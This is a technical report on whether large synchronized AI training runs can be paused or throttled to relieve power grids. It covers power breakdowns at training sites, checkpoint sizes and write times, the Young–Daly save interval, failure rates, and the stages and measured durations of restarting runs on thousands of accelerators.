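# Engineering limits on pausing and throttling synchronized AI training runs

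## How a synchronized training run works and where its power goes

Training an AI model means repeatedly running data through it, measuring the error and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce that error. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, which are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). In a synchronized training run, all the accelerators work on one job in lockstep. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes single jobs that span more than 100,000 GPUs and sites that have grown from under 10 megawatts (MW) to over 100 MW.

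When a grid runs short of power, its operator can ask large customers to use less for a while, which the industry calls curtailment. Training looks ideal for this because no users are waiting for answers from a half-trained model, and training software already saves a copy of the run, called a checkpoint, at intervals in case of failure. A site could therefore save the run, stop, and resume when the shortage ends. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, most of them at Emerald AI, which makes software for this purpose, call checkpoint intervals "natural pause points" in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026). NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* presents the idea for a general audience. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) gives the usual reason, that training runs separately from users' requests and can therefore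 be moved to another time.

In a simulation in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026), training accounted for 84.1 percent of the energy that data centers cut to help the grid. Much of that result follows from the assumptions. The training site had a capacity of 300 MW and could slow its chips until power fell to 52 percent. The inference sites, which answer users' requests, were smaller and could slow only part of their work, and that part only to 78 percent. The figure also covers only slowing chips, not saving a run and stopping it.

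The claim about saving and resuming rests on four premises:

1. Saving the run's state costs little.
2. The run restarts quickly once power is back.
3. Power falls a long way when the run pauses.
4. The grid tolerates the change, both when demand drops and when it returns.

Researchers who model the grid disagree about how training can stop and restart. Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices*, reject the assumption that a data center can switch on and off at arbitrary times. Because training carries its state forward from step to step, they argue, it can stop safely only at a checkpoint. But their model still assumes that a stopped cluster can restart within a 15-minute time slot. Cheng and Nguyen (2026), in *Checkpoint-Aware Coordination of LLM Training Loads for Power Grid Flexibility*,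 also drop the assumption of a quick restart. In their model, reading a checkpoint back uses time, power and storage bandwidth, and several jobs that restart at once can overload a transmission line.

### One training step

A run is one cycle repeated a very large number of times. Each cycle, or step, processes a batch of data and ends with a slightly changed model. In the forward pass, every accelerator runs its own portion of the batch through the current model and produces predictions. In the backward pass, it works back from the errors in those predictions and computes, for each parameter, how a small change would raise or lower the error. These numbers are gradients. The accelerators then combine their gradients over the network in an operation called all-reduce, which leaves each of them with the same average. Finally each applies the same update to its parameters. In the simplest form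 of training the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the size of the adjustment, N for the number of accelerators and g<sub>i</sub> for the gradient from accelerator i.

The lockstep follows from the sum. It needs a contribution from every accelerator, all computed from the same parameters, so nobody can begin step t+1 until the slowest has delivered its part of step t. If accelerator i needs a time c<sub>i</sub> for its computing, and combining the results takes a further time r, the step lasts

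$$T_{\text{step}} = \max_i c_i + r$$

and the average speed of the chips hardly matters. (Software can overlap some of the communication with computing, which shortens r but seldom removes it.) Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers*, use a median step of 3 seconds, of which the accelerators spend about 0.56 seconds halted at the barrier where they exchange gradients. That is close to the 0.65 seconds in a trace from a real multi-server rack. Power drops during each exchange, which is why demand swings from second to second.

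A straggler is a slow accelerator or machine that makes the rest wait. Stragglers are nearly unavoidable in large runs. Suppose each accelerator independently runs late in one step out of 10,000. In a run of 83,000 accelerators, the chance that at least one is late in any given step is 1 − 0.9999<sup>83,000</sup>, or about 99.98 percent. Some training methods let fast machines go ahead with slightly stale parameters, but Choukse and colleagues note that these methods reduce accuracy or slow the model's convergence.

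Synchronization makes it harder to curtail power. In a hall full of unrelated jobs, an operator who wants to use a quarter less power can switch off roughly a quarter of the machines and leave the other jobs alone. In a synchronized run, stopping any machine stalls all of them unless the software first reorganizes the job, and slowing a few machines is nearly as bad. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, who run such a cluster at Meta, describe a test of this in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). When they lowered the power limit of one machine in a training job, the whole job slowed, and the other machines also drew less power because they spent more time waiting. Their rule is to spread a cut evenly over all the accelerators in a job.

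### Three ways to divide the work

In the step above, each accelerator has a full copy of the model and processes a different slice of the batch. This is data parallelism, and the copies need to exchange gradients only once per step. Large models don't fit in the memory of one chip, however, so engineers also divide the model. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) briefly defines the two common methods. Tensor parallelism splits the matrix arithmetic inside a single layer across several devices. These devices must exchange partial results at layer after layer, so engineers usually place them close together on very fast links. Pipeline parallelism gives each device a different group of consecutive layers. Data passes from one device to the next, and devices sit idle at the start and end of a batch while the pipeline fills and drains.

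Large runs use all three at once. For example, splitting each layer 8 ways and the stack of layers 16 ways spreads one copy of the model across 128 accelerators, so a run with 100 copies uses 12,800. If one accelerator drops out, the other 127 in its group hold an incomplete model and cannot do useful work.

### Where the power goes

Each server contains accelerators, ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network cards. The servers connect to switches and storage, and the building provides cooling and power conversion. Engineers measure the building's overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity used by the whole facility divided by that used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means 0.2 MW of overhead for every megawatt of computing.

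The most detailed public breakdown of power use is for Meta's 150 MW site, which has about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators. The table scales the per-unit power budgets from Ardestani and colleagues up to the whole site.

| Part of the site | Budget per unit | Whole site | Share of 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their memory | 960 W each | 80 MW | 53% |
| CPUs and their memory | 100 W each, one per accelerator | 8 MW | 6% |
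| Switches linking accelerators inside racks | 9.4 kW per rack of 36 | 22 MW | 14% |
| Network between racks used for training | 11.1 kW per pair of racks | 13 MW | 8–9% |
| Storage, data preparation and other support | 10% of server power | 12 MW | 8% |
| Building cooling | 300 kW per main switchboard | 18 MW | on top |

Network cards, conversion losses and smaller items account for the rest. These figures are planning budgets. After measuring real racks under a training benchmark, the Meta team raised the limit per accelerator to 1,020 W, which increases the accelerators' share to 56 percent. The 150 MW seems to cover only the computing equipment, because the site's 60 main switchboards are rated for about 180 MW in total, including cooling. The accelerators' share of that 180 MW is 44 to 47 percent.

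Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, used GB200 system specifications to estimate that, at peak, accelerators draw about 41 percent of the power, the rest of the servers 22 percent, other computing equipment 9 percent, and cooling and losses 29 percent. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which accounts for the energy used for the Olmo 3 language models, multiplies accelerator energy by 1.74 to include other computing equipment and then by a PUE of 1.2, so accelerators account for 48 percent of the total. Estimates of cooling's share vary most. Chaudhary and colleagues assign 35 percent of site power to air handling and chillers in their model, while Meta allots cooling a tenth of each switchboard's rating. Climate and the type of cooling plant can explain some of the difference.

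Rated power can also overstate how much power servers use. Newkirk and colleagues found that servers with eight H100 accelerators, NVIDIA's previous generation, averaged no more than 76 percent of their rated 10.2 kW even in demanding training. If a site promises to cut its use by a percentage of its rated power, some of the promised reduction is therefore power it was not using.

Accelerators draw far less power when idle. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) at the National Laboratory of the Rockies measured 696 W for an H100 under a stress test and 72.5 W when idle, a fall of 90 percent. A CPU fell from 339 W to 64 W. A whole server's power draw falls by a smaller percentage because its fans, memory and network cards keep running. *Cooling Matters* (2025) reports that a liquid-cooled eight-GPU server drew 6.99 kW at full load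 and 1.78 kW idle, while an air-cooled one drew 8.16 kW and 2.17 kW. Cooling power falls later because the building and its coolant store heat. Chaudhary and colleagues give a response time of about one minute for air handling and about two for chillers.

### What a curtailment request specifies

Four quantities describe a request:

- depth, the size of the cut in megawatts or as a share of demand;
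- notice, the time between the request and the moment the cut must be in place;
- duration, how long it lasts;
- ramp rate, how fast demand may fall at the start and rise at the end.

The dispatch signals in Williams and colleagues' trials specified a power target, start time, duration and ramp requirements, and some came with no notice. The *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, a program of EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, uses the same terms in its March 2026 Flex MOSAIC framework. It also includes frequency of use and availability, which matter more for a standing agreement than for a single event. According to the Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators, the framework's notice periods range from five minutes to one day, and its durations from two hours or less to more than 24 hours.

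A site can reduce the power it draws from the grid in several ways. It can hold the run, pausing it while its state stays in accelerator memory and its machines stay reserved. It can release the run by saving its state, ending its processes, and freeing or switching off the machines. It can set a power cap, an upper limit on each accelerator's draw that the chip enforces by slowing its clock. It can use elastic resizing to change the number of accelerators in the run without stopping it. It can also use a battery to supply part of the load while training continues at full speed, which is the option Lu and colleagues favor.

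A training run can be held at the end of the current step, which is never more than seconds away, and in Cheng and Nguyen's model a held job continues without reloading anything. The run needs to stop at a checkpoint only if it is being released.

### An illustrative 100 MW run

This report compares responses using a hypothetical run that draws 100 MW. Its accelerators draw 70 MW when working and 10 MW when idle, and everything else draws a constant 30 MW. The grid operator asks the run's operator to cut power by 25 MW for three hours, with 15 minutes' notice. These numbers are assumptions, but the percentage and duration of the cut match a field test in Phoenix that NVIDIA describes, where a cluster of 256 GPUs cut its power by 25 percent for three hours.

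| | At work | Paused | Exactly meeting the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 70 MW | 10 MW | 45 MW |
| Everything else | 30 MW | 30 MW | 30 MW |
| Whole site | 100 MW | 40 MW | 75 MW |

The 70 MW figure overstates the accelerators' share, which is closer to half in published breakdowns. The constant 30 MW errs in the other direction, because CPUs and cooling also draw less power during a pause. The two errors roughly cancel. With Epoch AI's shares and the liquid-cooled server's idle draw, a pause at a 100 MW site would save about 47 MW if cooling and losses stayed constant and about 65 MW if they shrank in proportion. The assumed 60 MW is within that range, although the estimate mixes two generations of hardware.

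Pausing the run does cut power sharply, in this case by 60 MW when the operator asked for 25. Over three hours, the pause cuts energy use by 180 megawatt-hours instead of 75, and the run makes no progress. To meet the request exactly, the accelerators would have to keep running on 36 percent less power.

Fifteen minutes' notice allows about 300 steps of 3 seconds each, which is ample time to halt the run cleanly. The speed of the drop in power is harder to control. A 25 MW cut spread evenly over the notice period would reduce power by 1.7 MW per minute, but a run that halts between two steps sheds most of its 60 MW within seconds and puts that load back on the grid when it resumes.

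## What a checkpoint saves, what it costs and how often to write one

Saving a run involves two separate times, the stall and the write time. The stall is how long training stops during a save. The write time is how long it takes to get a complete copy onto storage that survives a power cut. In small tests, engineers have reduced the stall from tens of seconds to a fraction of a second, mostly by letting training continue while the data is being copied. The write time still depends on the amount of data and the speed of the storage, and it determines how much notice a run needs before its machines can lose power.

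### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint consists almost entirely of values stored for each parameter. Training usually computes with a 16-bit version of the parameter, which takes 2 bytes. The optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, requires more precision. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps a 32-bit master copy of each parameter and two 32-bit running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These three values take 4 bytes each, so *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter. The averages affect the size of every update, so the model's weights alone are not enough to resume a run as if it had never stopped.

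The rest of a checkpoint is tiny but necessary. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the states of the random-number generator and the learning-rate scheduler, along with configuration files. A run must also save its position in the training data. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that must train on every batch exactly once. The system records the data position after every step, because that file is very small, but saves the model and optimizer state only every 100 steps.

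Interrupting a training run has no visible effect on the finished model if the run resumes from a complete checkpoint. In *Checkmate*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an image model for 500 steps, then repeated the training but halted it at every second step and restored the saved state. The training-error curves of the two runs coincided.

At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes (TB). This size does not depend on the number of accelerators, because data-parallel copies of the model hold the same state and only one of them has to write it. Real checkpoints can be a little smaller. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, reports checkpoints of 1,295 gigabytes (GB) for a 102-billion-parameter model, or 12.7 bytes per parameter.

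### How long 14 terabytes take to write

Storage speeds differ by a factor of 50 between published systems. The lowest speed in the table is the average Lablup measured during saves, and the middle one is the rated maximum of the same storage. The highest is the sustained speed Meta reported for its Llama 3 storage, according to Bhardwaj and colleagues.

| Write speed | Basis | Time for 14 TB |
|---|---|---|
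| 40 GB/s | measured average, 60 machines writing | 5 min 50 s |
| 250 GB/s | rated maximum of the same storage | 56 s |
| 2,000 GB/s | sustained speed of Meta's storage | 7 s |

A storage system's rated speed is a poor guide to how fast a cluster will save, because requests queue when dozens of machines start writing at once. Estimates of checkpoint size should also be treated with caution. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that saving Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, took 1.2 seconds at 2,000 GB/s, which implies a checkpoint of 2.4 TB, or about 6 bytes per parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, the write would take 2.8 seconds at the same speed.

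### How much of the write training has to wait for

In a blocking write, all the accelerators finish a step, copy their shares of the state into their host machines' memory, and wait until storage has received everything, so training stalls for the whole write. This is the simplest method and the easiest to make correct, because the state doesn't change while it is being saved.

The usual way to shorten the pause is to copy the checkpoint from the accelerators to host memory first. Training waits for that copy, and a background process then writes the data to storage. Part of the copying can also overlap with the next forward and backward pass, because parameters change only at the end of a step. Training then has to wait only if the copy is unfinished when the next update is due. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster that saved checkpoints this way about every five minutes, writing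 more than 10 gibibytes per second from each machine and finishing within seconds.

With staging, the background write has to finish before the next save begins, or host memory fills up. How long a save stalls training also depends on the software. Red Hat warns that periodic saves in its training software still block the accelerators while writing to local disk, although the upload to remote storage runs in the background. In *GoCkpt*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured a stall of 12.2 seconds with the asynchronous save in PyTorch, a standard training framework, and 1.3 seconds with their own tuned version of the same idea.

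Some systems keep copies in the memory of other machines in the cluster, which is faster to reach than storage. Gemini, a 2023 research system, sends each machine's state to a neighbour over the training network. If one machine fails, its replacement can fetch the state from the neighbour, but a power cut erases both copies. Han and colleagues treat the loss of a whole rack as rare and keep a further copy on remote storage in case it happens. A site that switches machines off to help the grid routinely loses all the memory at once, so it still has to write checkpoints to storage.

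Several newer schemes aim to save at every step, or nearly so.

*GoCkpt* spreads one save over several steps. Training changes the state during the save, so parts copied at different steps do not match. The accelerators therefore also send the gradients for the parts they have already copied, and the host's processors use them to bring every part to the same step. Gradients take 2 bytes per parameter and the full state takes 14, so the extra traffic is small at first, but it grows with every step. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the whole transfer takes as long as *N* steps, an ordinary overlapped save stalls training for *N* − 1 steps and theirs for *N*(*N* − 1)/14. When *N* = 7, their method stalls training for three steps instead of six. They spread the transfer over at most seven steps, because beyond that the growing gradient traffic would cancel the gain.

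*TierCheck* saves compressed gradients at every step and the full state only every 50 steps. For large blocks of parameters, it keeps roughly the largest 1 percent of the gradient values. After a failure, it loads the last full copy and replays the gradients. The restored state is close but not identical to the lost one, and Han and colleagues tested the effect on the finished model only at 124 million parameters. *LayerCheck* also gives up exactness to write less data. It saves only the layers that have changed enough since their last save, so a restored model can combine layers from different steps. Sun and colleagues tested it in post-training, the shorter phase after the main run, and found that the error after a restart differed by at most 0.54 percent from that of an uninterrupted run.

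*Checkmate* removes the accelerators from checkpointing. The gradients already cross the network when the accelerators combine them, so programmable switches send a duplicate to ordinary servers, which keep their own copy of the model and apply the same updates. For a run of Llama 3's size, Bhardwaj and colleagues plan on 128 such servers and less than 0.8 percent more network equipment. But the method as tested needs every data-parallel group to exchange complete gradients. Llama 3 used a sharded form of data parallelism, in which each accelerator keeps only a slice of the optimizer state, and Bhardwaj and colleagues leave full support for sharding to future work.

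| Method | Cost to training | Model | Test system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking write | 36.8 s per save | 1 billion parameters | one V100S accelerator |
| Blocking write | about 15 s per save | 1.3 billion | four machines with A100s |
| Staged in host memory, PyTorch | 12.2 s per save | 1 billion | one V100S |
| Staged, tuned | 1.3 s; 1.0 s if overlapped with the next step | 1 billion | one V100S |
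| Copies on other machines, every step (Gemini) | training up to 3.5 times slower | up to 6.7 billion | 12 machines with A100s |
| *GoCkpt* | 0.44 s per save; 0.18 s in a refined version | 1 billion | one V100S |
| *TierCheck*, every step | steps 10.7–15.1% longer | 40 billion | 16 A800s |
| *Checkmate*, every step | none measurable | up to 13 billion | 12 machines with A100s, up to four CPU servers |

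The V100S figures come from Zhang and colleagues, the A100 figures from Bhardwaj and colleagues, and the *TierCheck* figure from Han and colleagues. Each group was testing its own system against rival systems, and no test in the table used more than 16 accelerators.

Small tests probably exaggerate how long training stalls in a large run, at least for the copy into host memory. When a model of 40 billion parameters is trained on 16 accelerators, each has 35 GB to copy. Salpekar and colleagues train on about 100,000 accelerators that hold 10 to 20 copies of the model. If that model had a trillion parameters, each accelerator would have 1.4 to 2.8 GB to copy. That would take about a quarter of a second or less at 12 GB/s, the practical maximum that Zhang and colleagues give for an older connection standard. The tests are much weaker evidence about shared storage and coordinating thousands of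 machines, which get harder as a run grows.

### The Young–Daly interval

Saving more often adds to the time a run spends stalled but reduces the work lost when something breaks. The standard formula for choosing how often to save comes from work by John Young in 1974 and John Daly in 2006.

Let δ be the stall per save, τ the time between saves and *M* the mean time between failures. Stalls take up a fraction δ/τ of training time. Failures arrive at a rate of 1/*M*, and if they strike at random moments, each one destroys half an interval of work on average. The fraction of time wasted is therefore

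$$W(\tau) = \frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

Every failure also costs a restart, but that loss does not depend on τ and drops out of the calculation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{\delta}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau^* = \sqrt{2\delta M}, \qquad W(\tau^*) = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{M}}$$

If each checkpoint stalls the run for 60 seconds and a failure occurs every three hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 60 × 10,800) = 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes. The run then loses 10.5 percent of its time, half to stalls and half to repeated work. That is near the 12 percent that Sun and colleagues cite from earlier research as the usual upper end for checkpointing, though they also cite extreme cases of 43 percent.

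The exact interval matters less than one might expect. Doubling it to 38 minutes raises the waste by only a quarter, to 13.2 percent. Shortening the stall or the time between failures changes much more:

| Stall | Time between failures | Best interval | Time wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 3 hours | 19 min | 10.5% |
| 1 s | 3 hours | 2.4 min | 1.4% |
| 60 s | 18 minutes | 6 min | 33% |
| 1 s | 18 minutes | 46 s | 4.3% |

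The formula assumes that the interval is much shorter than the time between failures, so the third row is only a rough guide. *SPARe* (2026) uses a later version that includes the time it takes to restart. With a ten-minute restart, the interval in the first example rises from 19 minutes to about 20.5.

Because of the square root, the first big reduction in the stall brings most of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues simulated a crash every ten minutes and ran each method close to its own best checkpoint interval. With blocking writes, which stalled training for 37 seconds, the model trained on 412 tokens (pieces of text) per second. The tuned staged write cut the stall to 1.3 seconds and nearly doubled the speed, to 758 tokens per second. The best version of *GoCkpt* raised it about 5 percent more, to 794.

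### How often large runs fail

The three-hour figure comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 accelerators. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 unexpected, or one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) gives 2.8, apparently because those figures include planned interruptions.

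Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that each failure during Llama 3 training forced Meta to repeat 4,096 GPU-hours of work, which is half of a 30-minute checkpoint interval on 16,384 GPUs. Over 419 failures, that adds up to 1.7 million GPU-hours, about 8 percent of the run. But they took the 30-minute interval from an earlier Meta paper about recommendation models, so it may not apply to Llama 3. Meta reported more than 90 percent effective training time. If repeated work had used up 8 percent, only about three minutes would have remained for each restart, so Meta probably saved more often than every 30 minutes. With the short stall that Bhardwaj and colleagues assume for each save, the best interval would have been 32 steps, or about two and a half minutes, and the waste would have been just over 300,000 GPU-hours.

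Interruptions per server have fallen, but training jobs have grown. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. Because the newer job was twice as large, it was still interrupted about every two and a half hours.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. In theory, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of accelerators, and *SPARe* cites measurements of this pattern on jobs with more than 32 GPUs. Scaling the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job this way would give about 50 minutes between failures. Either servers fail more often in the larger cluster, or the 18-minute estimate is pessimistic. Both figures are far below three hours.

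At that scale Meta writes a checkpoint to storage every 33 minutes (100 steps of about 20 seconds each), which is longer than the expected time between failures. This works because a failed group of machines can copy the current state from a healthy group. The stored checkpoint is for restarting the whole system, as Meta would have to do after an abrupt loss of power at the site. Such a restart would set the run back almost 17 minutes on average.

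### Planned pauses and the notice they need

Unlike a failure, a grid operator's request usually comes with a warning. *TrainMover* separates planned interruptions, such as scheduled maintenance, from unexpected ones that crash the software instantly. Planned stops are already routine. Llama 3's training had 47 in 54 days, a rate of more than 300 a year. In Lablup's records, stops that operators ordered soon after a save lost three to six minutes of work, while unexpected failures late in the interval between saves lost two to three hours.

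With enough notice, a run can save before its next scheduled checkpoint. Red Hat has demonstrated this with software running on a small job with two accelerators. When a signal tells the job to end, the software waits until both accelerators have finished the current update, then writes the state and exits. It waits because the accelerators could be in the middle of exchanging data, and saving immediately might make them block one another. If the system kills the job before the write is complete, the progress since the last checkpoint is lost.

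The minimum notice for a pause without lost work therefore depends on what happens to the machines:

$$\text{notice} \;\geq\; \begin{cases} T_{\text{step}} & \text{if the machines stay powered} \\ T_{\text{step}} + T_{\text{write}} & \text{if they lose power} \end{cases}$$

plus a few seconds for the signal to reach every machine. *T*<sub>write</sub> is the full time to reach storage. Staging a save in host memory shortens the stall but not this wait, since a checkpoint is useless until every machine has delivered its part. *TierCheck*, for instance, marks a remote checkpoint as valid only after all the parts have arrived, and ignores unmarked ones when it restores a run.

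For the trillion-parameter model with 20-second steps, the minimum notice is about half a minute at Meta's storage speed and a little over six minutes at 40 GB/s. The 15 minutes in the 100 MW example is ample in both cases. The shortest notice in EPRI's framework, five minutes, would be too little for the slower storage if the machines had to be off by the end of it.

A checkpoint rarely has to be finished before the site cuts power, because the accelerators can write it while they are idle. In the 100 MW example, idling alone cuts more power than the operator asked for. The amount of notice is a constraint only if the site must drop below its idle draw before the write is done.

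### Curtailments without notice

If the machines lose power without warning, the run restarts from its last complete checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 19 minutes, it loses 9.5 minutes of training on average. Repeating that work at 100 MW uses about 16 megawatt-hours, compared with the 180 megawatt-hours saved by a three-hour pause.

Unannounced curtailments hardly affect how often a large run should save. A run that fails once every three hours has 2,920 failures a year. Adding 50 unannounced curtailments raises the total number of interruptions to 2,970 and shortens the mean time between them by 1.7 percent. The best interval between checkpoints depends on the square root of that time, so it shrinks by less than 1 percent, from 1,138 seconds to 1,129. The 50 curtailments would destroy about eight hours of work in a year, compared with about 460 hours from ordinary failures.

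The result depends on failures being frequent. Lablup's much smaller cluster averaged 56 hours between failures, or about 156 failures a year. There, 50 more interruptions a year would shorten the best checkpoint interval by 13 percent and account for almost a quarter of lost work.

The calculation also treats curtailments as random, like hardware faults, but power shortages tend to fall in predictable hours. An operator who expects one can save shortly before it, so a run that saves at a fixed interval all year loses more work to curtailments than necessary.

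## What it takes to restart a stopped run

Restarting a run takes much longer than saving it. On the 504-accelerator cluster that Lablup studied, saving took about half a minute, while loading everything back took about half an hour. At ByteDance and Meta, which train on 10,000 accelerators or more, a full restart takes roughly ten minutes. Much of that time is spent bringing thousands of machines to the same starting point, and at several stages they all wait for the slowest.

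### The stages in order

First, a scheduler has to find enough free machines for the whole job, because a synchronized run needs all of them at once. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 28,000 training jobs that ran on one ByteDance cluster within a week. Jobs typically waited about 100 seconds for machines, and in extreme cases several hours. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues found that returning all the machines to the company's internal cloud and requesting them again took up to five minutes. Keeping the healthy machines and swapping in a few reserved spares avoided most of that delay.

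Each machine then downloads and starts a container image, which holds the training software and its libraries. ByteDance's images are 25 to 40 gigabytes (GB), but this stage takes only 20 to 40 seconds because the machines first download just the parts they need. Installing any missing packages and checking the machines' health takes another 100 to 300 seconds. The number of machines matters here because they all request the same files from the same servers. In one job on 1,440 machines, most finished installing within 60 seconds and fewer than 1 percent took as long as 92, but every machine had to wait for the last. In another job, 252 machines requested a package at the same moment, the server throttled them, and the failed downloads crashed the job.

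Next, the accelerators must connect to one another. Each belongs to several communication groups, such as one for the chips that share its layer and one for its counterparts in other copies of the model. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, sets up the connections within each group. In the standard version, every process contacts one coordinating process in turn, and the work of mapping the network grows with the square of the number of processes. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports that this setup took more than four minutes on 96,000 accelerators. Beyond 64,000 processes, connection queues overflowed and some connections dropped without an error message.

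Better software can cut this stage from minutes to seconds. ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) describes cutting it on 2,048 accelerators from 1,047 seconds to 361 by changing the synchronization step, and then to under 5 by removing most of the points where every process waited for all the others. With the same changes, more than 10,000 accelerators connected in under 30 seconds. By contrast, the setup in *TrainMover* took about 50 seconds on only 64. Meta made creating its main group up to 11 times faster. Even so, when Salpekar and colleagues used Meta's own version of NCCL, opening all the connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds on 98,000, an almost twelvefold increase in time for six times as many accelerators.

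The run can then load its checkpoint and resume from the right point in the training data. Li and colleagues report that, for a language model on 11,520 accelerators, loading the checkpoint took 3 minutes 13 seconds and restoring the data loader took 18.5 seconds. For a model that also handled images, on about a quarter as many accelerators, these steps took 10 minutes 12 seconds and 5 minutes 17 seconds because its checkpoint was much larger.

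Even after that, the first training step is slow because the software has to compile some of its programs for the accelerators and fill its data buffers. At Meta this step can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. The run also has to repeat any work it had done since its last checkpoint.

| Stage | Measured time | Growth with the number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
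| Finding machines | about 100 s at ByteDance; up to 5 min at Meta | depends mostly on what is free |
| Starting containers | 20–40 s | little, if machines share the download |
| Installing packages, checking health | 100–300 s | yes, through stragglers |
| Setting up communication groups | 17 s on 16,000; about 200 s on 98,000 | strong |
| Loading the checkpoint | 3–10 min at ByteDance | depends more on checkpoint size and storage |
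| Preparing the data loader | 18.5 s to 5 min | depends more on the data |
| Slow first step | up to several minutes | unclear |
| Repeating lost work | half a checkpoint interval after a failure | none, if the interval stays the same |

For the 11,520-accelerator job, launching the processes took 21 seconds and building the model and its connections took 41. With the checkpoint and data loader, the total is just over four and a half minutes. Adding ByteDance's typical times for containers and packages brings it to between six and a half and ten minutes. Two other figures are similar. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that recovery on 10,000 accelerators often takes more than ten minutes. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta give up to ten minutes on about 100,000, based on single runs because repeating the experiment would have cost too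 much.

These delays add up because large jobs restart often. Li and colleagues describe a job on 4,864 accelerators that had 26 full starts in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging.

### Half an hour to load a checkpoint

The cluster in Lablup's study had 63 machines with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators each. Sixty machines trained a 102-billion-parameter model and three were spares. Lablup, which makes the cluster's scheduling software, analyzed logs of 224 multi-machine sessions over 73 days, along with 55 days of detailed measurements.

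Saving went fairly well. The measurements show 523 saves, and Lablup estimates that each took 18 to 32 seconds, at an average of 16 percent of the storage's rated write speed. For most of the period the team saved every 2.2 hours, about three times the optimal interval of 45 minutes under the Young–Daly formula. Saves and lost work together took up an estimated 2.2 percent of training time. In the last phase, the team saved every 82 minutes and that share fell to 1.8 percent, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.7 percent.

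Loading was far slower, averaging 33 minutes across 20 restarts, with a median of 31. The cluster read data at 150.8 GB per second, or 21.5 percent of the storage's rated 700 GB per second. Reading the 1,295 GB checkpoint should have taken about two seconds at the rated speed and nine at the measured speed.

A restart loads more than the checkpoint, which explains part of the gap. The machines also read training data, and each filled about 200 GB of its memory with files, or 12 terabytes (TB) across the cluster. But reading 12 TB would take only 80 seconds at the measured speed, and 33 minutes at that speed would move about 300 TB. Either the average describes only the busier parts of the loading phase, or the machines read much of the data more than once.

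The rest of the delay came from how the machines read the data. Their requests averaged 440 kilobytes and spent 57 percent of their time waiting in a queue. Data also had to move from storage into the host's file cache, then into the program's buffers and finally onto the accelerators. Toward the end of all 20 restarts, reading slowed although the queues were not getting longer. Lablup attributes this to a few processes that were still restoring their shares after the others had finished. For these reasons, Lablup expects that doubling the speed of the storage network would do little to shorten a restart.

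An earlier problem on the same cluster was much worse. Starting a session on 60 machines took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four machines had shown nothing unusual. The training program was meant to read large continuous blocks, but the storage received many small, scattered requests, which overwhelmed the service that tracks files. The team gave each process its own data files and tuned the storage, which cut the time to under eight minutes. That figure probably covers only preparing the training data, since the full loading phase still averaged 33 minutes.

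Restarts of the largest runs probably typically take less than half an hour, because these runs are interrupted so often. With interruptions as frequent as Llama 3's, 33-minute restarts would have taken up a fifth of Meta's time. Meta's effective training time was more than 90 percent, which leaves at most 17 minutes per interruption for everything, including repeated work. Lablup's cluster failed so much less often that 33-minute restarts took up only about 1 percent of its time, so the team had much less reason to make them faster.

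### When a restart fails

A restart can also fail before training resumes. On Lablup's cluster, only 13 of the 104 sessions that people started by hand reached training. The scheduler's automatic retries produced 12 chains of attempts, 73 attempts in all. Retrying got training going again in four of those chains, three of which needed only one retry.

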